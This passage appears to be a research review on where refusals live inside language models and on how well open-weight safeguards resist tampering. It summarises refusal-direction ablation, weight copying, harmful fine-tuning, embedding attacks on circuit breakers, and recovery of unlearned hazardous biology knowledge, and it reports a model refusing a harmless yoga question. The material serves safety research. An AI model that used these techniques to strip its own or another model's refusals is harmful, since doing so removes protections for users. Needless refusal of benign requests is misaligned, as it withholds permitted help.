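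Some output edits cannot be rewritten as a linear change to the hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, such a change has 4,096 × 4,096 adjustable numbers, while the unembedding matrix has 32,000 × 4,096, almost eight times as many. An unconstrained correction like Chen and colleagues' ΔU can raise one token's score without changing the others, whereas a change to the hidden state generally affects many tokens.

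He and colleagues applied the edit only to the first token of each reply, and the unmodified model wrote the rest. They never stored W′ in the model. Such a brief intervention can change a whole reply, which fits Qi and colleagues' findings about openings. A permanent edit would affect every token, and its side effects could be larger.

The harmless test requests came from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound harmful but aren't, so this experiment covers the borderline cases missing from Chen and colleagues' work. The unsafe requests came from SORRY-Bench.

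| Model | Harmless requests answered, before | Harmless requests answered, after | Unsafe requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.3% | 72.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.8% | 93.1% | 31.8% |

All three models answered more harmless requests and no larger share of unsafe ones. He and colleagues had chosen the strength and number of directions using a separate set of requests, considering only settings that did not reduce refusals of the unsafe requests in that set. Even where the overall refusal rate stayed the same, a model could have started answering some requests and refusing others. The edit also did not address the unsafe requests that the models were already answering, which were more than a quarter of the total.

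The edit did about as well as methods that steer hidden states inside the network. On Qwen3-4B, the closest competing method answered fewer harmless requests (67.0%) but also fewer unsafe ones (21.6%), so the better method depends on which error matters more. Editing along random directions had almost no effect, even when He and colleagues matched the overall size of the change in the logits, so the gains came from the particular directions in V.

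These directions may stop being safe to use when the model changes. He and colleagues fine-tuned each model with a low-rank adapter to prefer the better reply in each pair, then applied the edit with its original settings. With the edit, Qwen3-4B answered more harmless requests (71.0%, up from 67.9%) but also more unsafe ones (38.6%, up from 25.0%). In the other two models, the edit slightly reduced unsafe answers. A developer who reuses such an edit after an update would need to retest both kinds of request.

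### Removing refusals

These studies provide direct evidence that output edits can add refusals to a base model and calibrate them in an aligned one, but no comparable evidence on removing them. Neither Chen and colleagues nor He and colleagues tried to make an aligned model comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuned Qwen model did give more unsafe answers, but this was a side effect, and the model still refused most unsafe requests.

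Shallow safety alignment gives some reason to expect that tuning the output layer could remove safety behavior. If safety training mainly changed the opening words of responses, an output edit might undo much of its effect, because the transformer blocks would then continue from a different opening.

Removing refusals may be harder than adding them. The blocks of a base model have had no safety training and readily continue either a refusal or an answer. In an aligned model, safety training has usually changed the blocks too, so their hidden states may keep making a refusal more likely after the first few words. The model can also refuse in many ways, and an edit that makes one kind of refusal less likely may leave the others. A test would need more than keyword matching, which could miss those other refusals and count them as successes.

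### Is safety training superficial?

Chen and colleagues' experiment was partly a test of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people. As evidence, Zhou and colleagues showed that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. The two sides disagreed partly about what words such as "knowledge" meant.

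Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated the hypothesis in terms of program length. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

C(T_δ) = min{length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ}.

If the program can also use a model with weights θ, the length of the shortest program becomes C(T_δ | θ). The restated hypothesis is that many useful tasks have high complexity without a pretrained model and low complexity with one. Because "low" has no single cutoff, Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked at how performance changes with program length.

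No general method can find the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the accuracy of the base model Olmo 3 32B on grade-school math from below 30% to 72.2%. This count excludes the model and standard software. Other tasks and performance levels needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Further training after pretraining made these programs much shorter. To reach the best math scores found with Olmo 3 7B, the base model needed about 5 million bits, while the post-trained model gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits.

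Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated output-only tuning on Olmo 3 7B for math, translation and following instructions. It produced neither short programs nor high scores. The programs are long because they have to contain a new unembedding matrix, and a matrix the size of Llama 2 7B's takes about 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits per number. They also see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to knowledge that a linear output layer can extract. A short prompt, for example, can bring out abilities that tuning the output layer can't.

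They did not test safety, but their definition shows what is wrong with using AdvBench to support the hypothesis. This line of Python contains 33 characters, or 264 bits:

`print("I cannot help with that.")`

A program with no language model could have a harmful rate of zero on AdvBench. Avoiding harmful answers on AdvBench is therefore simple even without a pretrained model, while the hypothesis is about tasks that are complex without one. Refusing harmful requests while answering borderline harmless ones would be a much better test.

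The experiment shows what tuning the output layer can do when the rest of the model is frozen. It would not show how an aligned model produces its own refusals, even if the tuned model imitated that model perfectly. Ordinary safety training can change every layer, and evidence from the middle layers suggests that refusal largely forms there.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about which layers training changes when a model learns new facts. The researchers fine-tuned four small language models on facts about films, such as which two actors starred together in an invented film. They then ran the original pretrained model on sentences like "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and swapped in fine-tuned weights at chosen positions in the text. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most probable next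 tokens.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. In the Gemma and Llama models, recall at the last token depended mainly on feed-forward steps in the later layers and on the matrices that carry attention output back into the hidden state. Replacing the fine-tuned unembedding matrix with the pretrained one barely changed the overall pattern, so the new facts were evidently mostly in the transformer blocks.

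Nief and colleagues let training change every layer, so their results show where training stored the facts, but not whether it could have stored them elsewhere. Refusal may also differ from recalling facts, since a base model can already decline a request. The same kind of swap could test this. If an aligned Llama 2 model still refused harmful requests with the base model's unembedding matrix swapped in, its refusals could not depend much on the changes safety training made to the output layer.

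## Where in the network refusals live

The results so far suggest a tempting argument about location:

1. Tuning only the input or output layer can change whether a model refuses.
2. If changing something changes a behavior, then the behavior is located there.
3. So refusals are located in the input and output layers.

The first premise is well supported. Soft prompts removed most refusals from some chat models, and editing a base model's output layer added refusals.

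Changing a setting can remove refusals even if the refusals aren't located in that setting. Sampling temperature, for example, is a single number in the sampling software, outside the network, so refusals can't be located there. Raising it flattens the next-token probabilities, so the software picks unlikely tokens more often. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven chat models at a temperature of 2. On average, the models kept 91.9% of the refusals they gave when the software always picked the most likely token.

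### Four meanings of "where"

The question of where refusals live combines four separate questions, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Part of the process | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Where does the hidden state show that a request is harmful? | A simple classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones |
| Decision | Where does the outcome, refusing or answering, become fixed? | Changing the hidden state there reverses the outcome, and later changes do much less |
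| Writing | Where do particular words, such as "I'm sorry", get high scores? | Those words rank first when researchers convert the hidden state into token scores |
| Control | Where can an outside change alter the result? | Any intervention that makes the model refuse more or less |

In the toy output layer described earlier, the blocks detect harm, and the output layer both determines whether the model refuses and produces the words. The model refuses when the refusal token scores higher than the answer token. Replacing "poison" with "soup" in the input could still change the result. In a real model, the blocks might determine whether the model refuses much earlier, and the output layer would only convert that result into words.

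### Recognizing harm without refusing

Language models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate directions in the hidden state, according to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without reversing their judgment of whether the request was harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model may refuse a request it internally judges harmless. *HARC* (2026) treats this separation as a weakness and fine-tunes models so that the two directions move together.

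*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that Zhao and colleagues extracted the harmfulness direction at the instruction and the refusal direction just after it, at the special tokens the chat template uses to mark turns.

These template tokens seem to collect information about safety. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) built a defense that inserts the markers for a new reply while the model is partway through one. A linear classifier told harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy at the inserted markers, but did consistently worse at the last word the model had written. Tang and colleagues had found that the harm signal faded partway through replies, but it may fade only at ordinary words. To fully locate refusals in the network, we therefore need a token position as well as a layer.

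Much of the ability to recognize harm seems to come from pretraining. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of three base models and their aligned versions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The classifiers scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on the aligned models. But a classifier given only which words each request contained scored about 0.84, so the others may largely be detecting vocabulary.

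The base model's frozen blocks probably already distinguished many harmful requests from harmless ones. This helps explain how Chen and colleagues could add refusals by changing only the model's output layer.

The refusal direction forms mostly after pretraining, at least in OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that directions representing moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, though later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The chat model's refusal direction, however, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction the same method gave for the base model.

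Reblitz-Richardson then copied parts of the hidden state between 42 pairs of matched requests to see what OLMo-3's refusals depend on. Copying a single harm direction affected refusals about as much as copying all the moral directions, whereas the model's moral judgments depended on the wider set. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left moral judgment almost unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusals seemed to depend on broader moral content.

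### A direction that controls refusals

The best-known evidence about what controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction in the hidden state that separated harmful requests from harmless ones on average. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

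The experiment gives much less evidence about location. It removed the direction from every layer at once, so it can't show which layer made the difference. The direction also comes from comparing harmful requests, which the model refuses, with harmless ones, which it doesn't. It could therefore combine the model's recognition of harm with its decision to refuse.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, changed only one layer at a time in ten models. Their method worked best near the middle of the network. At poorly chosen layers, it either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense.

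Later studies found that several directions can control refusals. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of hidden-state space, with up to five dimensions, in which every sampled direction influenced refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper's proposed explanation is that all refusals share a core set of features and each category adds others that affect its style.

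A simple example shows why several directions can cause a refusal. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal when the sum of two numbers in the hidden state exceeds 3, and a request sets those numbers to (1, 1). Adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) raises the sum to 4 and causes a refusal. A researcher who found any one of these directions could use it to cause refusals without knowing that the later layers use the sum.

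Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested more directly whether a model uses such a direction by itself. They studied a refusal direction at layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They treated the network as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another, and looked for edges before layer 15 that help produce the model's value along that direction.

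They then disrupted the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, about 1% of the total, and measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt. If p is the probability of refusing, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)).

| Condition | Mean log-odds of refusal | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 4.94 | 99% |
| Selected edges disrupted | −9.73 | Under 0.01% |
| Disrupted, with the layer-15 value restored | 4.10 | 98% |

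Restoring the single value at each prompt token recovered 94.2% of the loss. Disrupting random sets of edges made little difference. In this model, most of the information those edges contribute to refusal evidently passes through one direction in the middle of the network.

The result depends on how the experiment disrupts the model, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu don't claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional. They also stress that the components carrying an added steering signal aren't necessarily the ones that normally produce the behavior. Steering along one direction worked well for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, but that direction accounted for less than a third of the difference between the model's naturally sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies.

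### Moving refusals between models

To find the weights that carry refusals, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used one pair of models with a 28-layer Qwen architecture and another with a 32-layer Llama architecture.

Their largest test used the Qwen pair and 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. They chose 100 harmless requests in a similar way to test for over-refusal, and inspected the replies by hand.

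| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Everything in the first five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Everything in the middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Everything in the last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Everything in the first half | 24 | 4 |
| Everything in the second half | 44 | 7 |

The model that received only feed-forward weights refused 61 of the 100 harmful requests, even though it kept its own embedding and unembedding matrices. Most of these refusals therefore don't require changes to the input or output layer. This experiment is close to the swap proposed at the end of the previous section, but Zong and colleagues didn't copy either layer by itself.

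The feed-forward weights may account for more refusals than the attention weights partly because there are more of them. In this Qwen architecture, the feed-forward steps have about seven times as many weights as the attention steps, and copying them produced seven to eight times as many refusals. The experiment shows that the feed-forward weights contribute more to refusal in total, but not that each weight contributes more.

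Zong and colleagues also copied the feed-forward weights four layers at a time. Layers 8–11 had the largest effect in the Qwen pair, with 13 refusals out of 100, but layers 20–23 had nearly as many, with 11. The researchers then ran six searches, one for each combination of model pair and dataset, adding the most useful group of layers at each step. In all six, they added layers 8–11 first.

The six-out-of-six result is weaker evidence for this concentration than it appears. In the Llama pair, no single group of layers produced more than two refusals out of 30. On one dataset, no group produced any, so layers 8–11 were chosen by a tiebreaker that counted other safe answers.

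The effects of the groups also did not simply add up. As Zong and colleagues added groups to the Qwen model in the large test, refusals rose from 13 to 64 with six groups, then fell to 61 with all seven. In the Llama pair, the best single group produced two refusals out of 30 on one dataset, while all the groups together produced 21. We would expect this if the layers depend on each other, for example because a later layer uses a signal that an earlier one computes. Because the effects don't simply add up, it is hard to assign a share of refusal to a single layer, such as layer 8.

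### When the words appear

The words of a refusal become visible late in the network. Howard and colleagues examined 17 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to the hidden state from an earlier block to show which token would rank first if the network stopped at that block.

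At the position where the model wrote "sorry", that word ranked first in none of the 17 replies at block 18 of 28, in 14 at block 22, and in all 17 by block 23. The word that began the actual refusal, such as "cannot", ranked first at its own position in 10 replies at block 22 and in 15 at the final block.

Howard and colleagues could predict whether a model would refuse before it had written anything. In all seven models they tested, a linear classifier predicted refusal from the hidden state at the last prompt token with an AUC of at least 0.992.

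Howard and colleagues warn that the logit lens shows when particular words become the leading prediction but doesn't identify a causal decision point. The unembedding matrix is trained to read only the final hidden state. An earlier layer could represent the same choice in a form the matrix can't decode, so "sorry" may appear late because later blocks convert the choice into a form it can.

Evidence from Gemma 2 9B also suggests that later layers affect the wording of refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two groups of internal features, one linked to refusals about dangerous content and the other to replies that deflect the request. Their effects were most distinct at layer 20 of 42. Removing the first group at layer 31 changed the refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request".

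Kompella and Mahajan (2026) give the most detailed account of how recognizing a request that should be refused leads to a written refusal, in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Most of its 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18, are mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. Models like this often refuse a request in English but answer the same request in a less common language.

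At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.90, so the gap didn't come from a failure to recognize harm. The change in the hidden state that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. This change grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, though part of the growth may have nothing to do with refusal, since hidden states usually get longer with depth.

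Kompella and Mahajan next added the harm direction at layer 10. Adding it for a single pass through the network made refusal words more likely in the next few layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output. When they added it at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. In a separate comparison of layers, the intervention worked in 93% of cases at layer 8 but only 29% at layer 14. This suggests the outcome becomes hard to change after roughly layer 11 or 12.

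The last layer also affected whether the model refused. Some of its feed-forward networks pushed toward refusal, while its attention step pushed against it. Halving the output of that attention step turned 54% of the harmful answers into refusals and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A late layer can therefore change the outcome even if the decision normally happens earlier.

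A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had late components that pushed for and against refusal. However, the version Kompella and Mahajan tested doesn't write out its reasoning, so they tested their claims about how a refusal develops over many steps on only one model.

### The case against a fixed location

Some researchers doubt that refusal or safety has a compact location. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that no single direction identified the refusal decision in small Qwen models with an AUC above 0.73, while a classifier that used the whole hidden state reached about 0.85. In SmolLM2, however, one direction was enough.

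In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of directions specific to safety. They measured how safety training changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models and identified the main directions of that change. They then fine-tuned the models on math, harmful examples, or a mixture, and compared the new weight changes with those directions.

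Ponkshe and colleagues found that keeping the part of the new change that lay along the safety directions made both math training and harmful training more effective than keeping the same share along random directions. When they removed that part from the mixed training, the model became less harmful but also worse at math, so the directions seemed to matter for learning in general. They also compared hidden states and found that harmful and helpful prompts used overlapping sets of directions.

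Classifiers can separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly despite that overlap. For example, if two rows of points both run from left to right and one is slightly higher, the points in both rows vary mainly in the same direction, yet a horizontal line separates the rows completely. The findings are also compatible with a refusal direction, because a direction can influence refusals without being used only for safety.

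Lee and colleagues raise a different objection. They took models that had lost their refusals through harmful fine-tuning and replaced the hidden state at one layer with the original model's. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, this restored refusals when done at about layer 15 or later. That result might suggest that protecting the layers up to that depth would preserve refusals.

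When Lee and colleagues froze layers 0–17 and repeated the fine-tuning, refusals still almost disappeared. Replacing the hidden state now restored refusals only from layer 27 or 28 onward, so the damage had moved to later layers. The researchers identified and froze layers in five other models in the same way, and fine-tuning still removed nearly all their refusals.

The first location may still be correct. The original Llama model may well compute the decision to refuse by layer 15, and its later layers may then write the refusal. With the early layers frozen, the new training had to change the later ones, perhaps by disrupting how they turn the decision into words. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can prevent refusals at several depths, so we can't predict where the next change will act from a behavior's location in one version of a model.

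### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when we compare what each experiment actually located.

| Study | Model | What it located | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Qwen and Llama pairs | Feed-forward weights that transferred the most refusal | 8–11 of 28 or 32 |
| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | Qwen2.5-7B | A direction that restored refusal after disruption | 15 of 28 |
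| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | The depth from which an original hidden state restored refusal | 15 of 32, then 27–28 after freezing |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | The depth after which steering lost much of its effect | 11–12 of 19 |
| Howard and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | The depth at which "sorry" ranked first | 22–23 of 28 |

The results fit a rough sequence in which the middle layers largely determine whether the model refuses and later layers determine the wording. They don't establish that sequence for any one model, because most of the studies used different models and methods.

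Models differ in how they handle refusals. The refusals of OLMo-3 and Llama seem to depend on different information, and SmolLM2 has a single decision direction that Kwon did not find in Qwen. When Marshall and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a recurrent network, which isn't a transformer, the network produced nonsense. Safety training also varies, and a model trained on a few kinds of refusal could store them differently from one trained on many.

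The conclusion also depends on the type of intervention. Copying weights shows which stored changes are enough to produce refusals in another model. Replacing a whole hidden state shows that the later layers can continue from it, but not which part of it they use. Removing one direction shows that the direction matters, though it may also disturb other computations. Duration can also change the result. Kompella and Mahajan's intervention failed in a single pass but succeeded when they repeated it at every step.

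Finally, the studies measure different things. Howard and colleagues predicted refusals across a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, so a classifier that detected only harm could score well. Kwon looked for the decision to refuse separately from harm. This is harder, which helps explain the lower scores.

Results also depend on whether a study counts refusal phrases. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies with both keyword matching and a safety classifier. The two methods disagreed on about 11%, mostly on replies that contained no refusal phrase but that the classifier rated safe. Such replies rose from 7% to 30% of all replies when the researchers froze the early layers before harmful fine-tuning, and about two thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning. Freezing therefore preserved some caution even though explicit refusals had almost vanished. Keyword matching alone would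 miss this, and would also give a misleading picture of Gemma 2's change from refusals to warnings.

### What tuning the ends can show

If tuning only the output layer works, the final hidden state must contain the information needed for the new behavior in a form that a linear map can extract. With one refusal token and one answer token, as in the toy output layer, the boundary between refusing and answering is flat. If the tuned model also handles new requests correctly, their hidden states must fall on the correct sides of that boundary.

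The test needs to include borderline harmless requests to rule out a model that refuses everything. Chen and colleagues' perfect result on AdvBench therefore does not by itself show that harm is linearly readable. The HeadEdit experiment is more informative because it included such requests.

Even a successful test can't show which block computed the information, since a signal from layer 8 or layer 25 can reach the final hidden state. It also can't show that the original model uses the information when it refuses. A failed test could mean that the final hidden state lacks the information, that it holds the information in a nonlinear form, or that training missed a solution.

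Successful input-only tuning shows only that new input vectors can make the frozen blocks produce a different result. The refusal rate would fall if the new vectors stopped the model from detecting harm, or if they left detection intact but kept it from triggering a refusal. It would also fall if they disrupted the model so much that it neither refused nor gave a useful answer.

A harm classifier trained on the original model's activations could help show whether the tuning disrupts harm recognition or a later step. If the classifier still detected harm in the tuned model's middle layers while refusals disappeared, the tuning probably affected a later step. The classifier's threshold might need adjusting, because the tuning could shift the scores of all requests in the same direction.

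Replacing the tuned model's whole hidden state, as Lee and colleagues did, would not locate the effect of an embedding edit. Both versions of the model have the same blocks and output layer, so copying the original hidden states at every token position in any layer would restore the original next-token scores exactly. A more useful experiment would copy the hidden states only at the chat template's tokens, one layer at a time. If this restored refusals from a certain layer onward, that layer would be where the hidden states at those tokens first contained enough information for the remaining blocks to produce a refusal.

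## What this means for tamper-resistance

Anyone with a model's files can change its refusals by altering the input vectors, the blocks or the output layer, so a safeguard for an open-weight model has to withstand changes to all three. Developers have mostly built and tested safeguards against fine-tuning, which mainly changes the blocks.

### Defining tamper-resistance

To call a model tamper-resistant, we have to say which changes people can make, how much they can spend, and how much of the model's usefulness must survive. Let H be the highest harm score among the modified models M′ that meet these limits:

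H(C, b, u) is the highest value of harm(M′) among modified models M′ that can be made using only changes of kind C, within a budget b, while keeping at least a share u of the original model's ability.

The model resists tampering within those limits if H is low. H is a maximum over all the allowed candidates, so it can never fall when the limits are loosened to allow more kinds of change, a larger budget or a less capable changed model. An experiment tests only some of the candidates, so its worst result is a lower bound on H. It can show that a safeguard is weak but can't rule out a stronger attack.

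Studies of fine-tuning often measure effort in training steps. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced a defense called TAR and reported that fine-tuning could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of steps. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers report that the best defenses resist several hundred.

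The usefulness requirement can affect which defenses look good. Some defenses are meant to make a model useless if anyone fine-tunes it on harmful data. TamperBench excludes modified models that lose more than a tenth of their accuracy, so a model that collapses counts as resistant. *TamperTest*, another test framework, multiplies safety by capability throughout fine-tuning and scores the model by the area under the resulting curve. A perfectly safe model with only a tenth of its capability left would have a product of 0.1, so the same collapse would lower its score. TamperBench's approach suits a developer worried about misuse, but TamperTest's is better if the developer also wants the model to remain usable.

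### What fine-tuning tests miss

A model that passes a tamper-resistance test in which all its weights are tuned may still be vulnerable to tuning of its input or output layer alone. Resistance to every possible weight change would cover such edits, but a test includes only a few training runs. Each run usually changes many matrices a little, so the test may never come close to a model in which only one matrix has changed, and by a lot. Tests with low-rank adapters usually leave the embedding and output matrices unchanged, and soft prompts don't change any weights.

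TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and rewards weights that make it hard for such fine-tuning to produce harmful behavior. We can't infer from this how the model will respond if its weights stay fixed and its input vectors change.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) both found that defenses built against fine-tuning often fail against simpler changes that require no training.

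Protection against input changes doesn't carry over to changes to the blocks either. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) proposed CRL, a defense that trains the model's hidden states. Under attacks on Mistral 7B's input embeddings, CRL had the lowest StrongREJECT score of the defenses compared, by a small margin. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with the same defense. After malicious tampering, most of it to the weights, its StrongREJECT score averaged 0.85, the same as without the defense.

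Locking the input and output matrices would leave the blocks between them editable, and it wouldn't even prevent the effects of editing the matrices themselves. The HeadEdit experiment showed that some edits to the unembedding matrix are equivalent to a change in the final hidden state, which a few lines of code can make without touching the matrix. Code can also replace a token's input vector just after the lookup.

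### The TamperBench results

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defenses. They used nine kinds of tampering: six tune the weights on harmful data, two tune them on harmless data, and one changes the input vectors while the model runs. For each model and each kind of weight tuning, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those within the accuracy limit.

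In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74. If every reply were either a refusal or a fully specific and convincing answer, a score of 0.74 would mean the model answered about three quarters of the harmful requests. The table shows the average across models for tuning on harmful data. Jailbreak-tuning is fine-tuning that borrows from prompts written to defeat refusals.

| Tampering | Average StrongREJECT score |
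|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, three variants | 0.84, 0.79 and 0.76 |
| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | 0.81 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in another language | 0.76 |

In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After harmful tuning with a low-rank adapter, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions.

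Changing the input vectors had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it was the only method for which Hossain and colleagues did not search for better settings. One run took about three hours on an A100, a data-center chip, roughly as long as all 40 fine-tuning trials together. The comparison is therefore reasonably fair for someone with a fixed amount of computing time, but less fair as a measure of what each method can do at its best. A poorly suited fixed setting could make the method look weaker than it is, as may have happened with prompt tuning in PEFT-Bench.

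Added defenses helped little. The public TAR version of Llama 3 8B Instruct had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but before any tampering its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defenses to each of three models. Two of the defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' accuracy to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing among ten options. The average harm score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. The accuracy limit does not penalize these defenses, because it compares each tampered model with its own untampered version. A model this weak may get a high harm score for confident nonsense.

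The strength of the fine-tuning also made a large difference. The defense Booster would have looked successful if it had been tested only against fine-tuning with few steps and little harmful data, where it reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 once the researchers had tuned Booster's settings. Against full-strength fine-tuning, both defenses in that experiment left scores of at least 0.82 on all three models.

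### Average and worst cases

Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, train a model so that harmful content disrupts its internal processing. In the original evaluation, attacks on the input embeddings succeeded 15.7% of the time against a defended Mistral model and 9.6% against a defended Llama model. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with a stronger attack and reached a 100% success rate against both models.

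The 100% figure counts a request as answered if any of several replies was harmful. With one reply per request, the rates were 57.2% and 51.7%. Repeated tries alone could raise rates like these to nearly 100%. But the single-reply rates are already far above the original ones, so repeated tries explain only part of the increase.

It also matters whether one change has to work for every request. Let s(v, x) be the harm score when someone uses the input change v on the request x. A soft prompt or edited matrix that stays the same for all requests can at best achieve

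max over v of [average over x of s(v, x)].

Someone who chooses new vectors for each request can achieve

average over x of [max over v of s(v, x)],

which is never lower. Suppose there are two requests and two possible changes, and each change works on only one of the requests. The first formula gives 50% and the second gives 100%. The circuit-breaker result is therefore strong evidence about vectors that someone can change freely while the model runs, and weaker evidence about a retrained embedding matrix.

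The results from TamperBench and the re-evaluation are compatible. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one standard attempt at changing the input vectors has less effect on average than a well-tuned change to the weights. In the worst case, though, changing the input vectors can still get a harmful answer to nearly any test request, with or without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% success rate on three models without the defense. Circuit breakers might still make an attack take more time or computation, but a test that every model fails can't measure that.

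A low success rate in one test of embedding attacks is weak evidence of resistance. Reporting a range would help, as *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* does by giving the mean, maximum and minimum success rates over different attack settings. Readers can then see how much a defense's apparent strength depends on the attacker's choices. The choice of model also matters. Attacks on the input embeddings succeeded much more often on Mistral 7B than on Llama 3 8B, with both contrastive representation learning and circuit breakers as defenses.

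### Tampering as an evaluation tool

Tampering can also help test models that only their developer can modify. No evaluator can try every prompt, but a model that keeps its safeguards when someone changes its weights or hidden states may also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare this to testing a building under several times its expected load. They note that Meta reportedly did not include tampering in its safety testing before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

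Their main experiment tested unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B Instruct forget biology that could help someone cause harm, then tried to recover that knowledge with five kinds of text prompt and six kinds of tampering, including changes to the input embeddings. They designed each attack to work on any question, so it had to bring out knowledge rather than force a particular answer. Their embedding test is therefore closer to a shared soft prompt than to vectors chosen separately for each request.

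The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column is a rating of general conversation.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best text prompt | Best tampering | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
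| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
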